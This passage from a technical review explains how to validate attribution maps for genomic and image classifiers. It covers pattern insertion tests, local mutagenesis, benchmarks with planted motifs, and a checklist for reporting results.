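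The overlap was small in DINO and large in its successors. In one DINOv3 model, the strongest features formed smooth waves across the image, which must come from the model because white noise has no such waves. Lin and colleagues then scaled down the few feature directions that carried this structure, so that they varied no more than the others, and used the adjusted features to locate objects in ordinary photographs. For DINOv3-B, the share of photographs with a correctly located object rose from 42.5% to 68.1%, which shows that the structure found with noise also affects results on real images.

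Splitting into halves also works for attribution maps of random DNA. The letters differ between sequences, so whatever recurs in both halves comes from position, the ends of the sequence or overall composition. If a peak appears at the same place in both averages, a search for shared letters there is unlikely to find a motif.

### Inserting a candidate pattern

Averages suggest candidates, but a candidate could owe its place to something that tends to occur with it. To test it, an experimenter can insert it into random sequences and measure the effect. Koo and Ploenzke (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, set out the idea, and Koo and colleagues developed it into *global importance analysis*. For a pattern φ that starts at position i, the estimate is

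I = (1/N) Σₙ [ f(xₙ with φ at position i) − f(xₙ) ]

where x₁ to x_N are the random backgrounds. Each background serves as its own control, because the two sequences in a pair differ only in the letters that the pattern replaces. Koo and Ploenzke identify the result as an average causal effect, the quantity that a randomised trial estimates. Here the effect is on the model's output, not on a living cell.

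In the toy model, with b = 4.5 and backgrounds of 200 random letters, the average output is about 0.34 before TGACTC is inserted. Afterward, the output is always 1.5, an average increase of 1.16. The increase is 1.5 in about 40% of backgrounds, 1.0 in the 55% that already had a match with one wrong letter, and 0 in the 5% that already had a complete copy, so someone who tried only one background could get any of these values.

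| Inserted word | Average change, b = 4.5 | Average change, b = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TGACTC | +1.16 | +0.48 |
| TGACTA | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| AAAAAA | −0.01 | 0.00 |

The value for AAAAAA is slightly negative because inserting it sometimes overwrites a partial match. At b = 5.5, about 95% of random sequences have an output of zero and a blank gradient map, but inserting TGACTC still has a clear effect.

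### The RNA-binding protein RBFOX1

Koo and colleagues demonstrated the method on ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds short RNA sequences. In the version trained on RBFOX1, several weak binding sites together had seemed to produce a high score, but a map of one sequence can't show whether their effects are additive. So they inserted one, two and three copies of the motif, UGCAUG, into 1,000 random 41-letter sequences.

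The average effect rose linearly with the number of copies (R² = 1.000). The relationship was almost as linear for AGAAUG, which has two wrong letters (R² = 0.997). A high R² is easier to get with only three points per line, but the result supports a model that adds up the effects of separate sites. When two copies were too close together, their combined effect was smaller, which is consistent with two proteins being unable to occupy the same space.

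Koo and colleagues also used insertion to look for the motif without knowing it in advance. They inserted every possible six-letter word near the middle of the sequence, and UGCAUG had the largest effect. The effects of the motif and its variants agreed closely with laboratory measurements of how strongly RBFOX1 binds them (R² = 0.887, p = 0.0015). The comparison covered only seven sequences, but it is valuable because the measurements came from a separate experiment, not from the network's training data.

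A pattern the network has learned from the data can have a real effect on its output and still have little or nothing to do with the protein. For nearly all of the 244 experiments in the dataset, adding G and C near one end of the RNA raised the predicted binding. Koo and colleagues do not know why, but mention that several steps of the laboratory protocol could have caused it.

### When the background lacks what the pattern needs

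Random backgrounds may be out of distribution, and Koo and Ploenzke warn that a mismatch with the real data can easily give misleading results. The backgrounds may also lack something the pattern depends on. In the toy model that needs both TGACTC and AGATAA, with both thresholds set to 5.5, inserting TGACTC alone raises the average output by about 0.02, while inserting both raises it by 0.50. An experimenter who tested the two patterns only separately would probably dismiss them.

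The simplest response is to change the background. Koo and colleagues used seven kinds, including shuffled and dinucleotide-shuffled real sequences and four sets of unaltered real sequences with low to high measured binding. Their conclusions about RBFOX1 held for all seven. This is less reassuring for models trained on genomes, because their training data differ more from random letters than ResidualBind's do. Unaltered real sequences keep the context, but they may already contain the pattern, and in the toy model a second copy of TGACTC adds nothing.

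The position and spacing of motifs can matter as much as their letters. Koo and Ploenzke describe experiments with BPNet, a network that predicts where proteins bind DNA, in which researchers inserted two motifs at varying distances. A second Nanog motif nearby strongly increased the predicted binding at the first. Testing only one distance could have missed this. Varying the position also guards against errors that arise when the inserted pattern and its neighbouring letters happen to form another motif.

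An experimenter who suspects that a particular context matters can build it into the random sequences. The protein VTS1 binds the motif GCUGG in the loop of an RNA hairpin, a strand that folds back and pairs with itself. Koo and colleagues designed random sequences in which positions 6–16 could pair with positions 23–33, and inserted the motif either in the loop or in the paired stem. The network predicted higher binding when the motif was in the loop, although nobody had given it information about folding. As a control, they put the motif at the same positions in random sequences without a designed hairpin.

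### Mutating around a real sequence

When nobody knows what context a pattern needs, it may be better to start from a real sequence and change only some of its letters. Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, built a method called SEAM on this idea. Its usual steps are:

1. Make 100,000 variants of one real sequence, each with about 10% of its letters changed at random.
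2. Compute an attribution map for every variant.
3. Group the variants whose maps are similar, and average the maps within each group.
4. For each group, find the positions where the letters stayed the same and those where they changed more than usual.

At a mutation rate of 10%, a six-letter site survives intact in 53% of the variants, and two such sites survive together in 28%. The library contains thousands of variants with both sites, only one, or neither, all with nearly the same surrounding sequence. Any specific pair of substitutions occurs in about 110 variants, so the method can find effects that ordinary mutagenesis misses because they need two changes at once.

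The last step uses entropy, which measures how much the letters at a position vary. At this mutation rate, a position that doesn't affect the grouping has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. If the entropy is close to zero, every variant in the group has the same letter there, which suggests that the group's maps depend on that letter. If the entropy is well above 0.63 bits, the variants in the group have lost something at that position, usually a binding site.

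A pattern's effect can depend strongly on its surroundings, as an example from Seitz and colleagues shows. They applied SEAM, with a mutation rate of 1%, to the promoter of the human gene PIK3R3. In one group of variants, two mutations together created a CAAT box, a common promoter motif, and reversed the predicted direction of transcription. Either mutation alone changed little. The new direction relied on an initiator motif already in the original sequence, where it had no effect on the network's prediction because no CAAT box was nearby. Inserting that initiator into random DNA might also have had no effect.

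SEAM also separates the parts of a map that mutations change, such as binding sites, from a diffuse background that stays nearly the same in all the groups. At one human promoter, the background followed the GC content. Seitz and colleagues found similar backgrounds with different attribution methods and with networks trained on two laboratory assays, and concluded that the backgrounds probably reflect the biology of the sequence. But those networks shared an architecture, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the architecture. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would test for such an effect.

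SEAM tests a motif in realistic surroundings, but each analysis covers only the neighbourhood of one sequence, and the same motif may behave differently elsewhere. The method also starts from attribution maps, and Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore relies on the same assumption that contributions are additive. Global importance analysis measures the output directly and averages over many backgrounds, so it is better suited to testing whether a pattern works in general. If it finds no effect for a pattern that repeatedly gets high scores in real sequences, local mutagenesis is a sensible next step.

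### Positive and null results

A positive result from an insertion shows that the pattern raises this model's output on average in those backgrounds and at those positions. It doesn't show that the pattern is complete or exact, because at b = 4.5 even TGACTA has a positive effect. Comparing every single-letter variant helps to find the best version. A positive result also doesn't show that the model relies on the pattern in real inputs, where another feature may raise the output instead. To test that, an experimenter can replace the pattern in real sequences with many different random stretches and see whether the output falls. Koo and Ploenzke stress that learned patterns are not proof of a biological mechanism and need laboratory experiments to confirm them.

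The best words from a large search need to be tested again on new backgrounds. Even if none of the 4,096 six-letter words had any effect, the highest-scoring one would appear to have an effect of roughly three and a half standard errors, because it was selected from so many. Retesting removes this selection bias.

We learn less from a null result, and how much we learn depends on the experiment's precision. With 1,000 backgrounds and individual effects that have a standard deviation of about 0.35, as in the toy model, the standard error is 0.011. An average near zero then rules out an average effect of more than about 0.02 in backgrounds of that kind. A motif could still have larger effects that cancel, raising the output in some contexts and lowering it in others, so the individual differences are worth plotting. The output may also have little room to rise. Han and Kim's TBP classifier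 already averaged 0.983 on random letters, so no insertion could raise that average by more than 0.017. Measuring the logit instead avoids this limit.

Inserting a pattern known to affect the model is a useful control. If the control has no effect either, the backgrounds are unsuitable and the null result is not evidence about the candidate. If the control works but the candidate has no effect at several positions, in several kinds of background and next to its likely partners, it is reasonable to conclude that the model doesn't respond to the candidate alone or with those partners. This conclusion does not cover patterns that were not inserted.

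## Validating the procedure where the answer is known

When the checks find no motif in a real model, either the model never learned one or the checks missed it. A model trained on data with planted patterns helps tell these cases apart. The researcher runs every step as if the answer were unknown, then compares the conclusions with the patterns they planted.

### A planted pattern may go unused

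The comparison works only if the network uses the planted pattern. Suppose every positive sequence contains both TGACTC and AGATAA, and the negative sequences contain neither. A network can solve this task with TGACTC alone. If it does, a correct map would not highlight AGATAA, but a benchmark scored against both motifs would count AGATAA as missed.

The simulation in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* shows how misleading such a score can be. It used 32 random eight-letter motifs and a network built by hand. The network used eight motifs that affected the target and eight that didn't. It ignored the other 16, eight of which affected the target. If someone took the 16 motifs that affect the target as the correct answer, a perfect map of this network would appear to miss half of them, and half of the motifs it marked would look like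 errors.

A network's design can also prevent it from learning the pattern. Krismer, Hammelman and Gifford (2022), in *seqgra*, trained two networks on binding data for SOX2 and POU5F1, proteins whose motifs lie at most a few letters apart. One network had a convolutional layer that could recognise the pair anywhere in the sequence. The other had separate weights for every position, and its predictions were much less accurate. Integrated gradients put nearly all of the scores on the two motifs only for the convolutional network. The second network had probably not learned the motifs, but that conclusion depends on integrated gradients, so the experiment can't also test the method.

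Writing the model by hand, like the toy models in the earlier sections, can avoid the uncertainty. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides datasets with matching models whose correct attributions follow from their formulas. *ShapBPT* (2026) replaced an image classifier with a function that returns the share of an object's pixels present in the input, and repeated its tests on 574 images. For that function, the correct map gives every pixel of the object the same score and every other pixel zero. Hand-written models can reveal mistakes in a method or its code, but they lack the rough, partly random behaviour of trained networks. A method that does well on them may therefore still produce high false peaks on a trained network.

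### Letters and boxes

The alternative is to train a network and then verify which rule it learned. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) did this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* with a benchmark called SMERF. Its images are black 64 × 64 pixel squares that can contain a letter, a large box and a small box, each at a random place. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, so there are 12 combinations.

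Under one of the rules, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. The researchers trained a network on this rule and tested it on new images of every combination of objects, where its accuracy was close to perfect. Some combinations differ by only one object, so the researchers could see that adding a letter did not change the prediction but adding a missing second box did. They then compared the attribution maps with the rule they had verified.

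The benchmark has seven rules. In two of them, the label depends on one object. The other five involve several objects, and four of those are conditional. For example, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present and on the letter otherwise. The main measure was the share of total attribution that fell on the relevant objects, and the researchers counted more than half as a success.

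Under the simple rules, most of the ten leading methods had an average share above one half, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related DeConvNet did not. One version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination the researchers counted. When the image contained irrelevant objects, however, even the better methods assigned them some of the credit, although the rule had not changed.

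Under the complex rules, only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation succeeded on every combination, and only for the two-box rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network followed, so nobody could have inferred the rule from its maps. Results were even worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

These success counts cover only images that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects. The images closest to a pattern-free input are the ones without the relevant objects. Under the two-box rule, these are nine of the 12 combinations, and the benchmark expects no object to stand out in them. The share of attribution is not useful here because there is no correct object to measure it on. It would be more informative to compare the total size of the scores with their total size on images that contain both boxes. An image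 with one box is a partial match, since adding the other box would change the label, and a gradient could reasonably mark the box that is there.

### Realistic DNA with known motifs

Prakash and colleagues used the planting procedure described earlier to build five datasets of 400-letter sequences, each based on DNA accessibility in a different human cell type. The negative sequences also contained motifs, so a network could not succeed by detecting one motif anywhere in a sequence.

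For each dataset, they fine-tuned two existing networks, DeepSEA Beluga and Basset, and trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. They compared 19 algorithms, most of them variants of a few basic methods. For each sequence, they ranked the positions by the absolute value of their scores and measured how consistently motif positions ranked above the rest.

DeepLIFT tended to do best, followed by in silico mutagenesis. Integrated gradients sometimes did worse than gradient × input, probably because the networks give erratic outputs on mixtures of letters. Methods based on GradCAM did poorly, especially on the DeepSEA network, because of how GradCAM computes its scores.

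A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which looks for one feature along the whole sequence. Write A_ki for the activation of channel k at position i, and y for the output. GradCAM first computes one weight per channel by averaging the gradient over all L positions,

α_k = (1/L) Σᵢ ∂y/∂A_ki

and then scores each position as max(0, Σ_k α_k A_ki).

Suppose a network responds to a motif only in the middle half of a sequence. The gradient of the output with respect to that motif's channel is 1 in the middle half and 0 elsewhere. GradCAM averages this gradient across positions, so the channel's weight is 0.5. If one copy of the motif is in the middle and another is near the end, both have an activation of 1 and GradCAM scores both 0.5, although the second has no effect on the output. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the correct scores of 1 and 0. Prakash and colleagues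 found that this simpler calculation, applied to the same layer, usually beat GradCAM by a wide margin.

A GradCAM-based method did well in an earlier simulation, where the task was to detect one six-letter motif, CAGATG, in random DNA. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. The DeepSEA network's first-layer filters are eight letters long, so a single filter could match the whole motif, and the motif's context did not matter. A method can therefore do well in a test on short, independent motifs and still fail on more realistic sequences.

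This benchmark doesn't fully settle which motifs the networks used either. The networks' areas under the ROC curve were between 0.77 and 0.85, so they had probably not learned everything in the data. Prakash and colleagues give two possible reasons why mutagenesis came second. Changing one letter may not be enough to disrupt some motifs. Or some planted motifs may lack the context they need to have any effect, in which case mutagenesis correctly gave them low scores and the benchmark wrongly penalised it.

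For each dataset, the researchers scored the 10,000 training sequences that the DeepSEA network most confidently classified as positive. This reduces the problem of unused motifs, but it means the methods were ranked on how well they find motifs that are present, not on how few high scores they produce when there are none.

### Finding the motifs but missing the rule

Even a map that marks every planted motif may not show how the model combines them. *Beyond Motif Localization*, a 2026 study, tested five attribution methods on synthetic DNA sequences labeled by known rules, or "grammars", about the order, spacing or logical combination of motifs. Its new Grammar Satisfiability Score checks whether the signed attributions satisfy the rule's logic. Maps often located the motifs well but scored poorly when the rule required two motifs together or depended on context.

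Three toy models show why this can happen. They respond to TGACTC and AGATAA, each with a threshold of 4.5, so a complete motif has a response of 1.5. The first model, introduced earlier, outputs the smaller of the two responses, the second outputs their sum, and the third outputs the larger. The table gives their outputs in a background without close matches.

| Rule | Neither motif | Only one | Both | Mutagenesis map with both motifs |
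|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (smaller response) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | A loss of 1 at all 12 letters |
| Adds them up (sum) | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | A loss of 1 at all 12 letters |
| Needs either (larger response) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Blank |

The first two models have identical maps on a sequence with both motifs, although one of them does not respond to a motif that appears alone. Inserting one motif by itself distinguishes them. For the third model, the map shows neither motif, because each can substitute for the other.

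*Beyond Motif Localization* also found that the maps kept their structure as the researchers randomized more and more of the network's parameters. How serious this is depends on whether the randomization reached the motif detectors in the first layer. A map that mainly reflects those detectors would show the right motifs but little about the rule.

Rules that either of two features can satisfy can also cause attribution errors in language models. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) planted logical rules in 86 test cases for models that return probabilities over fixed answers. Delaunay used KernelSHAP, which estimates each word's contribution from the outputs for many combinations of kept and removed words. When either of two triggers was enough, KernelSHAP recovered 89.3–100% of the interacting pairs from logits but only 57.1–82.1% from probabilities,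 because probabilities level off near 1.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In the benchmarks so far, the researchers knew which pattern they had planted, but in practice a model may have learned something nobody thought to look for. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues deliberately created this situation. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs, put all the birds on pictures of sky and all the dogs on pictures of bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on sky and bamboo pictures with no animals, it gave the label that matched the background 97% of the time.

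An input without the expected pattern may still contain the pattern the network learned, and its high attribution scores are then correct. Someone who wanted pattern-free inputs for this classifier of birds and dogs might well have chosen pictures without either animal, but those pictures contained almost all the information the network used to classify. Its confident output on empty backgrounds would have been the first warning that they were not pattern-free.

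Adebayo and colleagues compared the saliency maps for 190 images with two reference maps. The first put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. The second also weighted the background by the map that the same method produced for the background alone. Measured by SSIM, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first reference, and all of them scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on the second. Random noise scored almost zero. The researchers conclude that the maps identified the background.

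The 97% is better evidence of what the network learned than the similarity scores are. SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad were the only methods that scored below 0.08 on the first reference, but they had the two highest scores on the second, so the result depends heavily on the choice of reference. A method that outlined bamboo stems would also produce similar maps with and without a dog. Maps from a network trained on ordinary backgrounds would show how much of the similarity comes from the pictures themselves.

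Also, the test on empty pictures shows only that the background was enough for a correct answer. The first reference map is correct only if the network also ignored the animals. Testing the network on pictures of birds in front of bamboo would show whether the animal or the background determines its answer when the two conflict.

Participants in the user study found this network the hardest to judge. Its median rating was 2 with both gradient maps and SmoothGrad, and 3 with integrated gradients, which was no lower than the normal network's. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

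### An audit of maps in genomics

Zhou and colleagues examined how researchers in genomics validate such maps and what happens when the validation is more systematic. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025 and checked 100 of them by hand, with 98% agreement.

In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Most papers showed one to three examples that agreed with known biology, typically without stating how many others the researchers examined. Only 2.81% included laboratory experiments to test the interpretations.

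Zhou and colleagues then ran their own comparison on five proteins. CTCF and MAX have long, strong motifs and were meant to be easy cases. SP1 binds in GC-rich regions and TBP in AT-rich ones, so these two tested whether base composition would distort the maps. GATA1 has a short motif, which tested precision. The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained DNA models (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3) on about 289,000 sequences in total and kept chromosome 9 for testing.

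They applied five methods to each model: DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The Categorical Jacobian measures how much changing one position affects the letters the model predicts at other positions.

The average rank correlation between methods ranged from about zero (integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian) to 0.373 (mutagenesis and LIME). Part of this disagreement is expected, because the Categorical Jacobian measures links between positions rather than contributions to predicted binding, and because a rank correlation over the whole sequence gives a lot of weight to the order of positions that hardly matter.

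The researchers also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of positions two lists share by the number that appear in either list. The highest average was 0.494, for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. These two methods shared roughly two thirds of each list, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the important positions. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions, which gives a Jaccard index of 13/27, or 0.48.

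**Faithfulness.** In the deletion test, the researchers replaced letters with N, from most to least important, and recorded the predicted probability. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a fully masked sequence and restores the most important letters first, so a quick rise and a large area are better.

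In the deletion test for CTCF with NTv3, mutagenesis made the prediction fall most steeply, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. The methods differed mainly over the first 20 to 50 letters deleted, about the scale of a motif. Integrated gradients generally did best across all five proteins, but for SP1 and TBP the predictions hardly fell with any method, as shown by areas under the deletion curve close to 1.

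Both tests are biased toward methods that work by altering the input, because they score a map by the effect of altering the input. The scores also depend on how the model responds to N. If the model's output stays high on a fully masked sequence, even the best possible ranking can't produce a small area.

The researchers took known binding sites from the UniBind database. In each sequence, they found the stretch of the same length as the known motif that had the highest total score, and measured how much of the motif it covered. The table combines these results for NTv3 with the model's accuracy and the share of all sequences that had a site in the database.

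| Protein | Sequences with a known site | Accuracy | Overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 41% | 0.950 | Medians above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 35% | 0.941 | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| MAX | 26% | 0.885 | Medians mostly 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | 11% | 0.872 | Mostly near 0 |
| TBP | 5% | 0.853 | Mostly near 0 |

An overlap near zero is about what chance would give. In a 500-letter sequence, a randomly placed ten-letter stretch covers on average about 2% of a ten-letter motif. Zhou and colleagues also show that it would be easy to pick a successful SP1 or TBP example from such results, since a few maps always highlight the site.

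### Why the maps missed the SP1 and TBP sites

Zhou and colleagues conclude that composition confounds the explanations. This could mean that the maps failed to show a motif the model was using, or that the model was using composition and the maps correctly omitted the motif.

Most of the evidence suggests that the problem is in the model. Only 5% of the TBP sequences had a known site. If the protein bound half of the sequences, about 90% of those still had no known site, so the network could gain little accuracy by learning the motif and more by learning whatever else the bound sequences share. The database may be incomplete, but it would have to be missing most of the sites to change this conclusion.

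The deletion test supports the same reading. If the prediction depended on one motif and collapsed once half of it was masked, masking letters in random order would give an area of about 0.5. For the area to be close to 1, all five methods would have to rank the motif among the least important parts of the sequence. More likely, no single stretch mattered much, although the model may also have treated N as evidence of binding.

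The dinucleotide shuffle tests this most directly. Han and Kim's TBP classifier scored shuffled sites far above real unbound DNA, so it did not need an intact motif. *The Mechanistic Invariance Test* found a similar reliance on composition in five DNA language models. Using 650 sequences, including scrambled controls, it traced the models' apparent recognition of regulatory elements to AT content (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Two of the models scored elements in the wrong position above elements in the right one. A 100-parameter model that took position into account solved the task perfectly, so the task was not too hard.

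If a model relies on composition, a correct map spreads attribution thinly over hundreds of letters. The highest ten-letter stretch is then wherever favourable letters happen to be densest, and it would overlap the binding site only by chance. Even a perfect map would therefore have an overlap score near zero.

To settle the question for a particular model, an experimenter can replace the known site in real bound sequences with random stretches of similar composition:

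- If replacing every copy of the motif hardly changes the output, the model does not rely on the site, and the map was right to leave it out.
- If the output falls sharply but the map gives the site a low score, the attribution method has failed.
- If the output falls sharply only in some sequences, the surroundings matter, and the next step is to exchange them.

*Explainable AI–Guided Virtual Experiments Reveal How DNA Sequence Context Shapes Gene Regulation* describes large-scale exchanges of this kind, which move motifs between contexts to separate the effect of the motif from that of its context. The smallest version uses four groups of sequences: bound surroundings with and without the motif, and unbound surroundings with and without it.

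For TBP, the replacement would probably change little. The result is harder to predict for MAX, whose motif was supposed to be easy. The model was accurate on MAX and many more sequences had a known site, yet the maps typically covered only 20–40% of that site, so a failure of the methods is more plausible. This reasoning does not extend to DNABERT-2, whose accuracy on MAX was only 0.587, because no method can find a motif that the model has barely learned.

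### Rehearsing the whole procedure

Zhou and colleagues recommend negative controls as a minimum standard. These include comparing the scores with random ones and applying the same method to shuffled sequences. Their audit does not report results for shuffled sequences, so it can't show how often the five methods would mark a convincing motif where there is none. A rehearsal with planted motifs can measure exactly that:

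1. Generate training sequences that resemble the real data in length, composition and number of examples. Programs such as Krismer and colleagues' simulator and *inMOTIFin* (2025) can plant motifs in them.
2. Plant some motifs that determine the label, and some that occur equally often in both classes. Keep a third set out of the data altogether. A procedure that reports motifs from the last two sets is producing false positives.
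3. Include a rule that needs two motifs together, and a difference in composition if the real data have one.
4. Train the same kind of network as in the real study, several times. Test each network on new sequences with every combination of motifs, as in SMERF, and base the correct answer on the rule it actually follows.
5. Give the networks and the pattern-free sequences to a colleague who doesn't know the motifs, and have them carry out the procedure from maps to insertion tests.
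6. Count the motifs they found, the motifs they missed and the false ones. Then check the noise threshold on new pattern-free sequences. If it should let 5% of them through, about 50 of 1,000 should have a peak above it, and a count outside roughly 36 to 64 means that the threshold is wrong.

If the procedure fails where the answer is known, it is unlikely to work on the real model. A success is less conclusive because simulated data are always simpler than real data. Krismer and colleagues also warn that good performance on both simulated and real data doesn't show that the two follow similar rules. The miss rate may be the most useful result of the test. If the procedure missed four of ten motifs that a network was known to use, then finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence that the model has learned nothing.

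### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that a map has meaning only alongside its assumptions, such as the baseline, the path and the way features are removed. Zhou and colleagues add guidelines on controls and on reporting failures, and advise stopping when methods strongly disagree. On pattern-free inputs, however, disagreement is expected, and its cause is often worth finding. The checklist below adapts both sets of advice to such inputs.

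1. **Model:** the architecture, the training data, the accuracy on each task, and the number of training runs.
2. **Inputs:** how you made them, how many there are, which patterns you scanned for, and the best partial match left in each.
3. **Outputs:** the model's average output and its spread on pattern-free inputs, real positives, real negatives and fully masked inputs.
4. **Attribution:** the output you explained (logit or probability), the method and software version, the baseline and path, any gradient correction, and whether the scores keep their signs. Give the results of at least one method of a different kind.
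5. **Model controls:** how similar the maps are to those from a randomized network and from a second training run, with the measure of similarity.
6. **Threshold:** the null set, the formula for the false discovery rate, any limits that overrode it, and the share of pattern-free inputs that still passed.
7. **Interventions:** the effect of inserting each candidate and of removing it from real inputs, with the number of backgrounds, the standard errors and the result for a motif known to work.
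8. **Faithfulness tests:** the deletion and insertion curves next to curves for a random order, and what replaced the deleted letters.
9. **Rehearsal:** the motifs found, missed and falsely reported when the answer was known, and how you verified that the network used them.
10. **Examples:** how you chose each map you show, and where it falls in the distribution of all maps. Include typical failures.
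11. **Laboratory tests:** the criteria for choosing candidates, fixed before the experiment and covering low scores as well as high ones, and every result, including the negative ones.
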